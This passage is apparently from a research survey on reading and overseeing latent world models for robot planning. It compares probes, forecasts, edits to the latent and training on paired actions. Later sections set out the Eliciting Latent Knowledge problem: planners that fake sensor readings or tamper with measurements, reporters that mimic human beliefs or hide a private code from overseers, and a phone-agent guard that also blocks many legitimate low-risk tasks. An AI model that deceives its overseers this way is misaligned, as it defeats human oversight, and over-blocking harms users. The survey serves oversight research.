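**Unknown dimension.** The theorem assumes that the latent has as many numbers as the world has variables. In a synthetic world with eight variables, Klindt and colleagues found that a latent that was too small recovered as many variables as it had room for and the rest poorly. It is not known which variables such a latent keeps, so it could drop the glass. LeWorldModel's latent is too large. It has 192 numbers, while a Push-T scene has five variables (two for the pusher's position and three for the block's position and angle). Five variables can supply only five uncorrelated linear directions, so the encoder must fill the others with nonlinear functions of those variables or with incidental detail. According to *The SIGReg Objective as Variational Free Energy* (2026), the Gaussian constraint then no longer determines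 which part of the latent carries the state. DSReg can find that part from the pixels. With latents two and four times too wide, it came within 0.001 of the best rotation that could be found using labels, though it was given the true number of variables.

**Dependent variables.** The positions of a cup and its saucer are usually correlated. The Gaussian constraint makes the latent's numbers uncorrelated, so two of them cannot exactly match both positions. If two variables have a correlation of 0.9, the best two uncorrelated numbers match them with an average correlation of only 0.85. If the variables have a correlation of 0.5, that average rises to 0.97, so moderate dependence does little harm. DSReg still improved recovery when Zheng and colleagues trained encoders on correlated variables, but Klindt and colleagues list dependent variables as an open question for the linear theorem on which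 DSReg rests.

**Actions.** An overseer wants to read predictions about what a push will do, but LeJEPA's theorem does not include actions. *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) adds them, for a world that follows $z_{t+1} = Az_t + Ba_t + \xi_t$ with Gaussian noise $\xi_t$. The guarantee then holds only if the least predictable variable is more predictable than the square of the most predictable one. Suppose the state and action determine 95% of the variance of the cup's next position but only 85% of the variance of the lamp's next brightness. The condition fails, because they determine about 90% ($0.95^2$) of the variance of the square of the cup's position.

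The recordings must also include different actions taken in the same state. If the arm slowed down near the glass in every recording, the data contain no evidence about a fast shove there, so a model can fit all the recordings and still be badly wrong about the shove. Zhang and colleagues show that this error can grow in inverse proportion to the variation left in the least varied direction of action. Perfectly separating the variables would make the wrong forecast easy to read but would not correct it.

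**Variables without names.** If all the conditions hold, each number in the latent state follows one variable, but the overseer doesn't know which one or with what sign. A few labelled images will identify the cup's position. If a number matches no label, the overseer can compare images where it is high with images where it is low, and often the answer will be obvious. But the theorems count something as a variable because it helped to generate the images, whether or not people have a concept for it. For example, the shape of a cable lying on the table is a sum of bends of different wavelengths. DSReg might, at best, assign one number to each bend, but nobody has a word for the third one. Concept labels avoid this problem by starting from words, but they leave out whatever has no word. Whether the cup will touch the glass, which is what the overseer most wants to know, is not a single variable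 in this sense. It depends on the positions and shapes of both objects, so someone has to find all of those numbers and calculate the answer from them.

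## Does the planner use what people can read?

Even when a probe reads a quantity accurately, the predictor may not use it to compute the next latent, and changing that quantity might not change the planner's choice. (A concept bottleneck makes the predictor work from the named values, but if those values also carry other information, known as leakage, the predictor may use that too.) *JEPA-x* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures three properties separately. Decodability is how accurately a probe can recover a physical quantity from a latent. Forecastability is how well a predictor can compute later latents from the present one and the actions. Control utility is whether an agent that plans with these forecasts succeeds, which requires the forecasts to rank the candidate actions correctly.

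### An accurate probe and a broken glass

Suppose a probe on the cup-pushing arm's latent decodes the glass's position to the millimetre and always classifies correctly whether the glass is standing. Suppose also that the arm never touched a glass in the training recordings. A predictor that copies the glass unchanged from each latent to the next fits all of those recordings. When that predictor rolls out the short push, the probe outputs "upright" at all five steps, but the real glass falls when the arm makes the push. The probe's output is correct, because the predicted latents did contain a standing glass.

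Now suppose the predictor does forecast the fall. The planner scored the short push at 3.8 and the long one at 4.1, and it picks the push with the lower score. If the fallen glass accounts for only 0.2 of the 3.8, that is still the short push. The fall would have to add more than 0.5 to change the choice. An overseer who reads the rollout can still see the fall and stop the arm, so a bad ranking harms oversight less than a bad forecast does.

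Trained models sometimes choose a failing plan over a successful one. *D-JEPA* (2026) reports an audit in which each model did this in eight of 96 starting situations. More accurate prediction doesn't always help. In *When Do Better Visual World Models Make Better Plans?*, Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) trained DINO-WM on Push-T and LeWorldModel on Cube until each model's prediction error had fallen by 23%. On Push-T, the choice of plans improved half as much as it would have with perfect knowledge of the outcomes. On Cube, it didn't improve, because the extra training had removed errors that didn't affect which plan looked best.

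### Predicting the physical future

JEPA-x adds a second encoder to LeWorldModel, which turns the simulator's record of the scene into a latent $z^s$ of the same size as the image latent $z^o$. The record lists each object's shape, size, position and rotation, along with the state of the gripper. It contains no speeds or forces. One predictor $P$ continues both histories, and each prediction has to match both of the latents that follow:

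$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m,n\in\{o,s\}} \big\|P(Z_t^m, a_t) - z_{t+1}^n\big\|^2 + \beta\,\big[\mathrm{SIGReg}(z^o) + \mathrm{SIGReg}(z^s)\big].$$

$Z_t^m$ is the recent history of latents from images ($m=o$) or physical records ($m=s$). Write $p^o$ and $p^s$ for the two predictions and $\mu$ for the average of $z^o_{t+1}$ and $z^s_{t+1}$. The four prediction errors then add up to

$$2\,\|p^o-\mu\|^2 + 2\,\|p^s-\mu\|^2 + \|z^o_{t+1}-z^s_{t+1}\|^2 .$$

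The last term pulls the image latent towards the physical latent of the same scene, and the other two terms train the predictor to output the midpoint between the two latents. Wen and colleagues discard the physical encoder after training, so the finished agent takes only images as input.

To measure forecastability, they freeze the image encoder, throw away its predictor and train a new one, using the same small network for every encoder. This matters because an encoder and a predictor that train together can settle on changes that are easy for that one predictor to follow. The new predictor then makes a rollout of 20 steps, and its error at step $h$ gives the relative drift:

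$$\mathrm{drift}(h) = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat z_{t+h}-z_{t+h}\|}{\mathbb{E}\,\|z_t - z_{t+h}\|} .$$

A drift of 1 is no better than predicting that nothing will change. The reported figure is the average over the 20 steps.

The main comparison covers 22 combinations of objects and tasks on a simulated table, such as stacking an eraser on a block. All the models use the same image encoder, training data and planner. "State regression" is the usual kind of grounding loss, in which a head uses each image latent to estimate 85 numbers that describe the scene.

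| Training | R² for the object's position | Relative drift | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| images only (LeWorldModel) | 0.978 | 0.361 | 53.6% |
| state regression | 0.991 | 0.373 | 53.7% |
| image latent copies the physical latent | 0.991 | 0.516 | 57.7% |
| JEPA-x | 0.978 | 0.104 | 78.2% |
| JEPA-x with mismatched records | 0.958 | 0.540 | 3.6% |

State regression made the position easier to read and changed nothing else. JEPA-x left the position as readable as before, cut the drift by 71% and raised the success rate by 25 points. These results are averages over three training runs, whose success rates differ by only a few points. Similarly, in the ablation of PSG-JEPA, the head that made the robot's state readable hardly changed planning.

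For the model in the last row, Wen and colleagues paired every video with the physical record of a different episode and kept the wrong pairs throughout training. A probe could still recover the object's position with an R² of 0.958, but the agent almost never succeeded. The other model's agent usually succeeds, but its probe's R² differs by only 0.02, so someone comparing only the probes would see little difference between the two models.

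Adding a head that predicts the physical future isn't enough to improve planning. Wen and colleagues trained versions whose head predicted either the next physical state or the change in it from the image latent and the action. These versions succeeded in 54.4% and 51.3% of trials, respectively, about the same as with images only. JEPA-x plausibly differs because its predicted latent must itself agree with the physical future, whereas a separate head can learn the physics in its own weights without changing the predictor. The experiment doesn't isolate this cause.

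Low drift does not guarantee success either. A version of JEPA-x with separate predictors for images and records had slightly less drift (0.101) but succeeded less often (73.0%). When Wen and colleagues trained a separate model for each of LeWorldModel's four standard tasks, JEPA-x had the least drift on all four, but its success rate clearly rose on only two, from 74.7% to 94.8% on TwoRooms and from 64.9% to 78.7% on Cube. State regression also helped on Cube, where it reduced drift from 0.507 to 0.393 and raised success to 70.2%, in line with the gains other groups found on that task.

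One small demonstration may matter more to an overseer than the averages. Wen and colleagues fitted position probes to the image-only model and JEPA-x, each with an R² of about 0.98, and used them to read the models' rollouts of the same stacking movements. At the end of a rollout, the reading was off by an average of 3.1 cm for the image-only model and 1.4 cm for JEPA-x. The image-only model predicted that the eraser would land beside the block, but it landed on top. This was a single episode with three rollouts, but it shows that two probes that fit equally well can give much more useful readings for one model than for the other.

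JEPA-x's latent also varies in fewer directions, with an effective dimension of 57 out of 192, compared with 96 for the image-only model. Reducing both latents to the same number of directions did not close the gap in drift, so the lower dimension alone doesn't explain it. Still, the loss trains the image latent to match a record that covers only rigid objects and the gripper. Spilled water is not in that record, so JEPA-x may represent it less well than LeWorldModel does. Wen and colleagues did not test for anything outside the record.

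### Weight, drag and stiffness that no camera can see

A probe for position can look good in almost any model because position is visible in each frame. Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Can Latent World Models Know?*, made a harder test called PokeWorld, in which a robot finger pushes a disc around a flat arena. All the discs look the same, but every episode has a new mass $m$, drag $\gamma$ and contact stiffness $k$. The disc's velocity $v$ follows

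$$m\,\dot v = k\,d^{3/2}\,n - \gamma m v + f_w ,$$

where $d$ is how far the finger presses into the disc, $n$ is the direction of contact and $f_w$ is the force from the walls. A heavier disc gains less speed from the same push, and a disc with more drag slows down sooner. Stiffness hardly affects the motion. It mainly makes the force on the finger peak higher and for a shorter time.

The models are related to LeWorldModel and predict the latents 1, 4 and 16 steps ahead. Tan and colleagues varied whether a model received the finger's touch sensor readings as input and whether it had to predict future readings. They also trained a separate network to estimate each quantity from the raw observations, which shows how much a model could have learned. For stiffness, that network reached an R² of 0.78.

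| Touch as input | Touch as prediction target | R² for stiffness |
|---|---|---|
| no | no | −0.03 |
| yes | no | −0.01 |
| no | yes | 0.43 |
| yes | yes | 0.50 |

(The models in the second and fourth rows also received the finger's position and speed as inputs, and the last one predicted them too.) Giving the model touch had no effect unless it also had to predict touch. A model that doesn't have to predict touch can drop the signal without raising its prediction loss, as LeWorldModel did with the red ball. A nonlinear probe gave the same result, so the linear probe had not simply missed stiffness stored in a nonlinear form. When Tan and colleagues left the moments of contact out of the touch loss, the readout of stiffness fell from 0.49 to zero.

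### How strongly does a forecast depend on a quantity?

Tan and colleagues then asked whether the forecasts changed with mass, drag and stiffness as much as the real outcomes do. They call the answer the slope ratio:

$$S = \frac{\text{change in the forecast per unit of the quantity}}{\text{change in the true outcome per unit of the quantity}} .$$

Suppose two cups slide freely for 0.8 seconds from a speed of 60 cm per second, one with a drag of 1 per second and the other with a drag of 3. They travel about 33 cm and 18 cm, so the true slope is $(18-33)/2 = -7.5$ cm per unit of drag. A model that predicts 27 cm and 24 cm has a slope of −1.5, so $S = 0.2$ and the predicted effect of drag is a fifth of the true effect. If the model predicts 24 cm and 27 cm, $S$ is −0.2, because it predicts that the cup with more drag travels farther. Predictions of 28 cm and 13 cm give $S = 1$ although both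 are 5 cm short, so a good slope ratio doesn't rule out a constant error. Tan and colleagues fitted the slopes by regression on well over a thousand episodes, holding the starting state and the other hidden quantities fixed.

For pushes, they compared two action sequences from the same state, such as a push and no force at all. The effect of the push is the difference $\Delta y$ between the two outcomes, and the error of the predicted effect is

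$$E^\Delta = \frac{\sum_i (\Delta\hat y_i - \Delta y_i)^2}{\sum_i \Delta y_i^2},$$

which is 0 for perfect predictions and 1 for a model that predicts no effect.

PokeWorld's standard models could not have passed this test for mass, whatever their latents contained. Their forecast for 16 steps ahead has the form $\hat z = W_h h + W_a\,\varphi(a) + b$, where $h$ summarizes the past and $\varphi(a)$ encodes the actions. Replacing action sequence $a_0$ with $a_1$ changes the forecast by $W_a[\varphi(a_1)-\varphi(a_0)]$. This change does not depend on $h$, so the predicted effect of a push is the same for a light disc and a heavy one.

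Tan and colleagues therefore trained three models that combine the past with actions in a small neural network. All three also received the disc's position and speed. The second was also trained to predict combinations of force and motion that reveal the hidden quantities, using auxiliary targets computed from the simulator's state. The third received the true values of those quantities.

| Quantity | Measurement | Baseline | Auxiliary targets | True values given |
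|---|---|---|---|---|
| mass | R² of the probe | 0.10 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| mass | slope ratio of the push effect | 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.56 |
| mass | error of the push effect | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| stiffness | R² of the probe | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.93 |
| stiffness | slope ratio of the push effect | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.89 |
| stiffness | error of the push effect | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| drag | R² of the probe | 0.06 | 0.41 | 0.70 |
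| drag | slope ratio after release | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.55 |

The auxiliary targets raised the R² for reading mass almost fivefold, but the predicted effect of a push did not improve. Even the model that received the true mass hardly improved. A constant guess, equal to the average effect of a push, has an error of 0.51, lower than that of all three models, though the guess comes from a set of test pushes that the models never trained on. Results were better for stiffness, presumably because the models learn to predict the force peak.

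Drag was the clearest case of the model's predictions contradicting what a probe could read from it. In free glides, a probe could read drag almost perfectly from the model with auxiliary targets, and a probe fitted on general recordings still reached an R² of 0.82. But this model predicted longer glides for discs with more drag. An overseer using the probe would have read the drag correctly and had good reason to trust a forecast that got the effect of drag backwards.

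Conversely, the standard model with all the sensors had a slope ratio of 1.04 for glides, although linear probes recovered drag from it much less well. This may be because its latent holds the distance the disc is about to travel, which depends on both speed and drag, without holding drag separately. A low probe R² is therefore weak evidence that a model doesn't use a quantity.

### The training target of the forecast

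The latent encoded the mass, so Tan and colleagues looked for the fault in the part of the model that makes the forecast. They froze the latents from the model with auxiliary targets and trained new forecasting networks on the same set of pushes. A network trained to predict the future latent had an error of 0.34. Training a network to predict the difference between the two outcomes instead lowered the error to 0.19, while giving the first network the true mass, drag and stiffness lowered it only to 0.33.

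The same experiment shows that a network can have a low average error even when its forecast barely depends on mass. With latents from the baseline model, in which mass is barely readable, the network trained on differences also had an error of 0.19. But its slope ratio for mass was only 0.06, compared with 0.60 for the network that used the more readable latents, so it adjusted its forecast much less for heavy discs. Readable mass did help here, once the training target rewarded its use.

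Both JEPA-x and PokeWorld are small. PokeWorld's models and JEPA-x's image encoder each have about five million parameters, and the physical labels in both studies come from a simulator. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that larger models trained on more varied data might make more quantities readable without special targets. It is harder to guess whether those models would also use the quantities properly in their forecasts.

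### Force on real robots

Tan and colleagues repeated the comparison of force as an input and as a prediction target on RH20T, a collection of recordings from real robot arms with wrist force sensors. They trained on 2,947 recordings from one type of arm and tested on tasks that were not in the training data. When the model received force and was also trained to predict it, a probe recovered the present force with an R² of 0.88. When the model received force but was trained to predict only latents, the probe's R² was −0.16. It was 0.91 before any training, so training on latents alone removed the probe's access to a signal that was there at the start.

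Predicting force from images alone didn't work (−0.21), though it had in the simulator. The images were small and grey, and may not have shown how hard the arm was pressing. The model with force as both input and target scored 0.47 at predicting the force 0.4 seconds later, about the same as a network trained directly on the raw sensor history (0.46).

This supports the practical rule that a model should have to predict any quantity people want to read. The results show less about how a robot would use force. The recordings have no labels for mass or friction, and nobody can replay a recorded scene with a heavier object, so Tan and colleagues could not calculate slope ratios for the real arms.

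### Testing a reading before relying on it

Anyone who plans to oversee a model through a probe should test the model's forecasts as well as the probe. For the cup-pushing arm, a simulator could place the glass at many distances from the path and record how often it falls. If the model's predicted falls become rarer with distance at about the same rate as the simulated ones, its forecasts depend on the glass's position as they should. Accurate probe readings of the position in those scenes would not show this.

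The latents a probe learns from also matter. *ATM* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained versions of LeWorldModel so that a head could recover the action from a predicted change in the latent. This is easy to achieve because the predictor receives the action as an input and can copy it into its output. On Push-T, the error in recovering actions fell from 0.17 to 0.01 for predicted changes but barely moved for real ones (0.18 to 0.17). Probes fitted on these predicted changes did much worse on real ones, because the predictor had encoded actions differently from the way real latents do. A probe for the glass should therefore learn from real frames before it is used on predictions, as with image decoders.

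Across the Cube models, planning success had a rank correlation of 0.81 with how well actions could be recovered from real changes, and 0.50 with the ordinary prediction loss. *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models* (2026) proposes checking the planner's ranking more directly, by carrying out random plans and calculating the rank correlation between the planner's scores and the real costs. This shows whether the scores track the outcomes, which people may not be able to tell even if they can read every quantity in the latent.

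A more demanding test is to edit the latent and check whether the prediction changes. An overseer could edit $z_1$ so that the probe reads the glass as ten centimetres further from the path, then run the short push through the model again. If the model still predicts a collision, the predictor is probably getting the glass's position from information the probe doesn't use. This result would not be conclusive, because the edit may have produced a latent unlike any real one.

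In *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models*, Liu and Chen (2026) made such edits in a model of two colliding discs whose hidden state has 192 numbers. They compared hidden states for pairs of scenes that differed only in one disc's velocity, and found the four main directions in which the states differed. A linear formula then gave the edit for any requested change in velocity. They applied the edit once and let the model run for 12 steps without further correction. The discs followed the intended new path in at least two of three newly trained models, the standard Liu and Chen had set in advance.

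Edits to position failed the checks that an edit changes what it should and nothing else. The velocity edits had an advantage because the model had trained on scenes with changed velocities. The model also received the discs' positions and speeds as numbers instead of images. The four directions don't correspond to four named quantities, and the effect of an edit quickly spread through the rest of the hidden state. An overseer can use such edits to check a reading, but they don't provide a readable list of variables.

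### Training on the difference an action makes

PokeWorld's forecasting networks improved when they learned the difference between two outcomes. Wu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Two Actions from One State*, build a whole world model around this idea, called Fork-JEPA. Recordings normally show one action per state, while a planner has to compare several. Suppose that near a given state $s$ the outcome of an action $a$ is roughly

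$$y = u(s) + Ba + \epsilon ,$$

where $u(s)$ is the part that doesn't depend on the action, $B$ is the effect of the action and $\epsilon$ is noise. If the recordings lack varied actions in the same state, many combinations of $u(s)$ and $B$ fit them. Wu and colleagues therefore collect paired runs from a restored simulator state, as Resani and Shi did. Subtracting the outcomes gives

$$y - y' = B(a-a') + (\epsilon-\epsilon') ,$$

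and the unknown $u(s)$ is gone. Fork-JEPA adds a loss that makes the predicted difference between the latents match the measured one:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{fork}} = \|(\hat z^{\,a} - \hat z^{\,a'}) - \mathrm{sg}(z^{a} - z^{a'})\|^2 .$$

This loss can't replace the ordinary prediction loss. Suppose the goal is at 0 and two actions lead to 0 and 1, so the first is better. A model that predicts −1 and 0 gets the difference right but prefers the second action. The prediction loss on ordinary recordings prevents such shifts. A third loss, called lookback, requires a small network to recover the previous latent from the next one and the action.

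In TwoRooms, a linear probe could read the state from LeWorldModel's predicted latents (R² = 0.91) but not the difference that an action made (R² = −0.10). With Fork-JEPA, the scores were 0.98 and 0.69. The 0.69 should be interpreted cautiously, because a formula that used only the actions did even better in open space. Near walls, where the same movement can have no effect, the formula's median error was 0.48, compared with 0.14 for Fork-JEPA and 0.99 for LeWorldModel.

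| Task | LeWorldModel | With lookback | With forks | Fork-JEPA (both) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TwoRooms | 86% | 100% | 88% | 100% |
| Push-T | 92% | 82% | 94% | 94% |
| Cube | 66% | 72% | 76% | 80% |

Planning improved on TwoRooms and Cube, but lookback alone accounts for the whole gain on TwoRooms. The pairs of runs mattered most on Cube, where the probe could still hardly read the effect of an action from the predicted latents (R² rose from zero to 0.06). The planner therefore benefited from information that an overseer using a linear probe would have missed. Wu and colleagues also added forks to a model that already trained on physical state labels, and its success on Cube rose from 74% to 78%. This suggests that the labels had not made the forks redundant, although a gain of four points over 50 test episodes and three training runs could be chance.

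The Cube results also show that a model can get better at predicting distance to the goal in latent space even when that distance is a poor guide to where the cube ends up. Wu and colleagues ranked 64 candidate plans in each of about 200 situations and carried all of them out. Fork-JEPA's predicted distances agreed better than LeWorldModel's with the latent distances between the real outcomes and the goal (a rank correlation of 0.63 against 0.48 after one block of movements). Both models' predictions agreed poorly with physical distance to the goal, and Fork-JEPA's were slightly worse (0.08 against 0.11).

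The extra runs are easy to collect in a simulator. For Cube, 1,000 pairs added 0.5% to the recorded data, though training on Push-T took 60% longer. Small errors in restoring a real table to its earlier state may be tolerable, since simulated errors of up to 1% lowered success by at most six points on TwoRooms and Push-T. No one has yet tried this with a real robot arm, where the first run may break an object that the second run needs.

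## What can an overseer catch by reading predicted futures?

Suppose the cup-pushing arm has an ideal readout. The decoder draws everything the camera will see, every forecast comes true, and the planner relies on the same quantities that people read. An overseer can stop the short push, because the third picture shows the cup against the glass. But another push might knock the glass over behind the arm, where the camera can't see it. The decoder would correctly draw five pictures without a broken glass, and the overseer would approve the push.

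The danger grows if a planner searches for plans whose predicted pictures people like. A push that hides the damage looks as good as a push that avoids it, so a wide enough search will find both. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) studies this problem more generally, using the example of an AI that guards a diamond.

### The guarded diamond

A diamond sits in a vault full of sensors and machinery. A learned predictor takes the camera's recent images and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts the video the camera will record. People judge such videos, a second model learns to imitate their judgments, and a search picks the actions whose predicted video that model rates highest. Many action sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow. One might keep a thief out, another might leave a fake on the pedestal, and a third might block the camera with a screen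 that shows the diamond in place, but the video looks the same in all three cases.

A better decoder doesn't help. Write $g$ for the camera, so that a scene $s$ produces the image $g(s)$. A decoder that minimizes squared error learns to draw the average image that goes with a latent:

$$D(z) = \mathbb{E}[\,g(s)\mid z\,].$$

If the intact vault $s$ and the robbed vault $s'$ produce the same image, the decoder draws the same picture for both, even when their latents differ.

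Even a simple agent can end up with a plan that looks safe on camera but isn't. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) simulated a vehicle that overheats on a hot plate but looks burnt on camera only after it leaves. They trained a world model on camera images, a classifier that flags overheating, and a policy that avoids whatever the classifier flags. The policy learned to stay on the plate. When they added infrared images, it learned to drive off. The training labels recorded the true temperature in both cases, so correct labels were not enough when the images didn't show the temperature.

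### Why labels from people do not settle it

Christiano and colleagues argue that the diamond's predictor must represent the tampering internally, since it correctly predicts what the camera shows afterwards. They therefore consider adding a reporter, a second output that uses the predictor's internal state to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still on the pedestal. Probes and grounding heads are simple reporters.

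Their argument is weaker for a compact latent. Once a screen permanently covers the camera, future images no longer depend on the diamond, so a latent trained only to predict images can discard information about it. The theft may then be readable only in the latents for the moments when it happens, and an overseer who reads only the end of a rollout would miss it, however good the reporter is.

People can label only the episodes they understand, and two very different reporters fit those labels. The direct translator works out from the predictor's state what is really in the vault and puts it in human terms. The human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the video and the actions. Write $q_i$ for the true answer in episode $i$ and $h_i$ for the labeller's answer. With a loss $\ell$ that is zero for a match, the two reporters score

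$$L_{\text{translator}} = \frac1n\sum_i \ell(q_i, h_i), \qquad L_{\text{simulator}} = \frac1n\sum_i \ell(h_i, h_i) = 0 .$$

If the labellers are always right, the translator and the simulator both have zero loss, so the data doesn't favour the translator. If fakes fool the labellers in 10 of 1,000 episodes, the translator's answers differ from 10 labels while the simulator's match them all, so training favours the simulator. A linear probe is far too small to model a person's reasoning, but to act as the simulator it only has to find a direction in the latent that follows how the glass looks instead of how it is.

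Christiano and colleagues look for ways to make the labels more accurate. Someone could operate the vault, plan a deception and then label the episode truthfully. This person would know which of a hundred software flaws the plan exploits, even if an observer might overlook it. But a reporter that simulates a more careful observer, who checks all hundred flaws, would match these labels too. It would still miss an attack based on physics that nobody knows. AI assistants could teach people more physics, but the predictor may learn it far more easily than anyone can explain it. In the worst case, the best predictive model contains nothing that corresponds to a diamond, and people can't use it to label anything except the images.

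*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) instead trains a language model on judgments from overseers of varying quality, tells the model which quality applies, and asks for the judgment of an ideal overseer at deployment. The Alignment Research Center, where Christiano and colleagues wrote their report, had considered a similar idea. It objected that the model may learn how the labels at each level of quality came about, and then behave badly when asked for a level that no real process could have produced.

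### Images, quantities, concepts and slots

The problem differs for each kind of readout. It applies fully to decoded images, because the decoder is trained to reproduce the camera image.

For physical quantities, what a grounding head learns depends on where its labels come from. On a real arm, it learns to predict the joint sensor's reading. If a vision model draws the boxes around objects, the head learns to predict where that model will draw them, which might include a box around a photograph of a glass. A simulator provides better labels because it has the glass's true position even when the arm covers it. A head that followed only appearances would get those scenes wrong, so training would favour the direct translator. Most results on grounding come from simulators, whose labels are in this respect better than any a person could supply from video.

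The simulator's advantage may not carry over to a real robot. When the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for solutions to the diamond problem, some entrants proposed training in simulation. The center replied in *ELK prize results* that a reporter may translate directly in the simulator and still simulate people in the real world. Preventing this would take a wide range of very realistic simulations, which the center considers prohibitively hard to build.

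In a concept bottleneck without leakage, the predictor has no knowledge beyond the concepts, so there is little left to elicit. But if the encoder learned "glass upright" from images that people labelled, the concept may still mean only that the glass looks upright. If the prediction rules are written by hand, a planner can't exploit a covered camera, because no rule mentions one. But a learned predictor could learn that certain arm movements keep "glass upright" at 1, whatever happens to the glass.

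Slots group the features of an image, so a perfect replica would take over the diamond's slot, and a screen showing the vault would get no slot of its own. But if the thief is in view for a few frames, he may get a slot, and an overseer could then notice him even though nobody had listed thieves in advance. The identifiability theorems don't help with the hidden diamond either, because they are about recovering variables that affect the image, and a diamond behind a screen no longer affects it.

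### More sensors

A second camera behind the arm would show the broken glass, and Christiano and colleagues agree that many independent sensors are a good precaution. But they worry about relying on sensors when a powerful search keeps looking for ways around them. The Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* examines several refinements, including showing the labellers extra sensors that the predictor never has to forecast. A human simulator can predict those sensors as well, and then predict what people would conclude from all of them.

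Another refinement is to run experiments afterwards and count the fewest actions needed to expose tampering. In the center's counterexample, tampering that took 200 steps can be exposed in 10, while tampering that took 1,100 steps needs 100. Faking signs of tampering in an untouched room takes fewer than 100 steps, so the room with the most tampering looks safer than a normal one.

In *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) built four text datasets for this problem, with several measurements of each outcome. When all the measurements are positive, a detector has to decide whether the outcome occurred or the measurements were tampered with. It is given trusted cases, in which overseers understand the actions well enough to avoid tampering, and a wider set in which some cases involve tampering but nobody knows which. Roger and colleagues saw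 much room for improvement in both the detectors and the datasets.

More sensors clearly helped on a real robot without an adversary. In another experiment by Kim and colleagues, a robot arm held a pan of wax over a hotplate and had to lift it before the wax passed 72°C. The arm lifted the pan in 3 of 20 trials with a world model trained on camera images alone, and in all 20 with a model that also received infrared images. It also did so in all 20 with a third model that received only camera images but had to reconstruct the infrared images as well.

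That third model had not learned to measure temperature. Kim and colleagues estimate that its encoding of the camera image removed about 15% of the uncertainty about whether the wax was overheating, compared with 22% for the camera-only model and 85% for the model with infrared input. It had probably learned that lifting a pan cools it. Its arm lifted the pan earlier than the arm of the model with infrared input, and at much more variable temperatures. An overseer who decoded an infrared picture from this third model would mostly see a guess about how hot such a pan usually is.

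### Variables closer to what matters

A designer could have the model predict quantities closer to the harm, such as the force on the glass, instead of adding cameras. The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to choose these quantities separately from the task. Two histories can lead to the same predicted reward but differ in a variable needed to choose a safe action.

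Adding touch to camera input improved a model's spill predictions in Kim and colleagues' last experiment, where a robot arm tilts an opaque bottle that may contain rice. The camera shows a spill once it happens but not whether the bottle is full. In 50 trials with a full bottle, the camera-only model estimated the probability of a spill at below 20% for more than half of the movements that caused one. The model that also received touch data made that mistake once.

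Kim and colleagues then set each model's alarm threshold from recorded spills, aiming to let about 12% of spills through. In new trials with a full bottle, the arm spilled 14% of the time with either version. With an empty bottle, it completed the pour in 60% of trials using the version with touch but only 18% using the version without it. Stopping the robot more often can thus make a poor forecast about as safe as a good one, provided the new situations resemble the recorded ones.

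The ELK objection still applies to better variables such as force, because the head that predicts force is trained on readings from a sensor that something could disturb. Some prize entrants therefore looked inside the predictor for a difference between a direct translator and a human simulator. A direct translator might need to read only a few numbers near the cause of the event, while a human simulator needs to read enough to reconstruct the video, so training could penalize a reporter for reading too much. In the center's counterexample, it is sometimes easier to work out from a few numbers what people will believe than what is true.

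The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* outlines a later approach. The idea is to use cases without tampering to find the normal reason why the diamond appears in the predicted video, then check whether that reason still holds for each new plan. For the cup-pushing arm, an alarm would go off whenever the glass looks upright for some unusual reason, even if nobody could say what it was. The center acknowledges that the outline hides a lot of complexity.

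### Prediction through human concepts

A designer could also make another AI rely on the reporter's answers, given in human terms, to guess the predictor's internal state or forecast the next observation. True answers should help this AI more than answers that just repeat what people believe. Many of the prize-winning entries took this approach, which is similar to a concept bottleneck.

In the center's first counterexample, a reporter hides information in the wording of its answers. A designer can prevent this by allowing only yes-or-no answers. But the reporter could still hide information by using a private code to answer questions that people can't check, such as questions about what is happening on the dark side of the moon. The overseer needs to know whether tampering took place, but when tampering is possible, people can't check that either, so the reporter's answer could follow the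 code instead of being truthful.

A concept bottleneck with rounded values could contain a similar hidden code. Twenty yes-or-no concepts have over a million combinations, and training can use those combinations as a code where the labels don't determine every value.

In a related proposal, the predictor hands part of its work to a model of human reasoning, which should be useful only if it receives a true description of the scene. As a counterexample, the predictor could describe an invented scene in which the output of a computer in the corner decides what happens next. The model of human reasoning would then do whatever calculation the predictor needs, even though its picture of the world would have almost nothing to do with the vault.

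The center received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes for entries that withstood every counterexample it had published by then. It then described new counterexamples to those entries. The new one for the yes-or-no version also assumes that the private code takes little computation. The center claims only that such failures are possible, and it was looking for methods that work in the worst case. The arguments are a good reason not to treat any of these readouts as a guarantee against a very capable planner, but they are much weaker evidence about a robot arm whose search covers a few hundred pushes.

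### Acting on a readable forecast

A more ordinary problem with current agents is whether anyone acts well on a forecast they can read. The largest experiments use agents that operate computers and phones or do simulated household tasks. The agents' world models are language models that predict in words, often from a picture of the screen. These experiments therefore test how well agents use readable forecasts, not how well anyone can decode a latent.

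Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *SeerGuard*, built such a system for phone agents. It first rejects openly malicious requests. Before each tap, it then describes the screen that would follow, labels the action safe or unsafe, and ends the task if the label is unsafe. The test had 150 high-risk and 100 low-risk tasks. Yu and colleagues report weighted scores, which imply these rates without and with SeerGuard:

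| Agent | High-risk tasks carried out | Low-risk tasks refused | Low-risk tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 37% → 13% | 1% → 22% | 92% → 65% |
| Gemini 3.1 | 46% → 16% | 0% → 26% | 93% → 69% |
| Qwen3-VL | 43% → 13% | 0% → 17% | 42% → 34% |

SeerGuard prevented about two thirds of the harmful outcomes, but the two stronger agents also lost about a quarter of their useful work. With Qwen3-VL, the check before each tap accounted for nearly all of the reduction in risk. None of the three ablations removes only the forecast, so it isn't clear how much of the benefit came from predicting the next screen and how much from judging the action.

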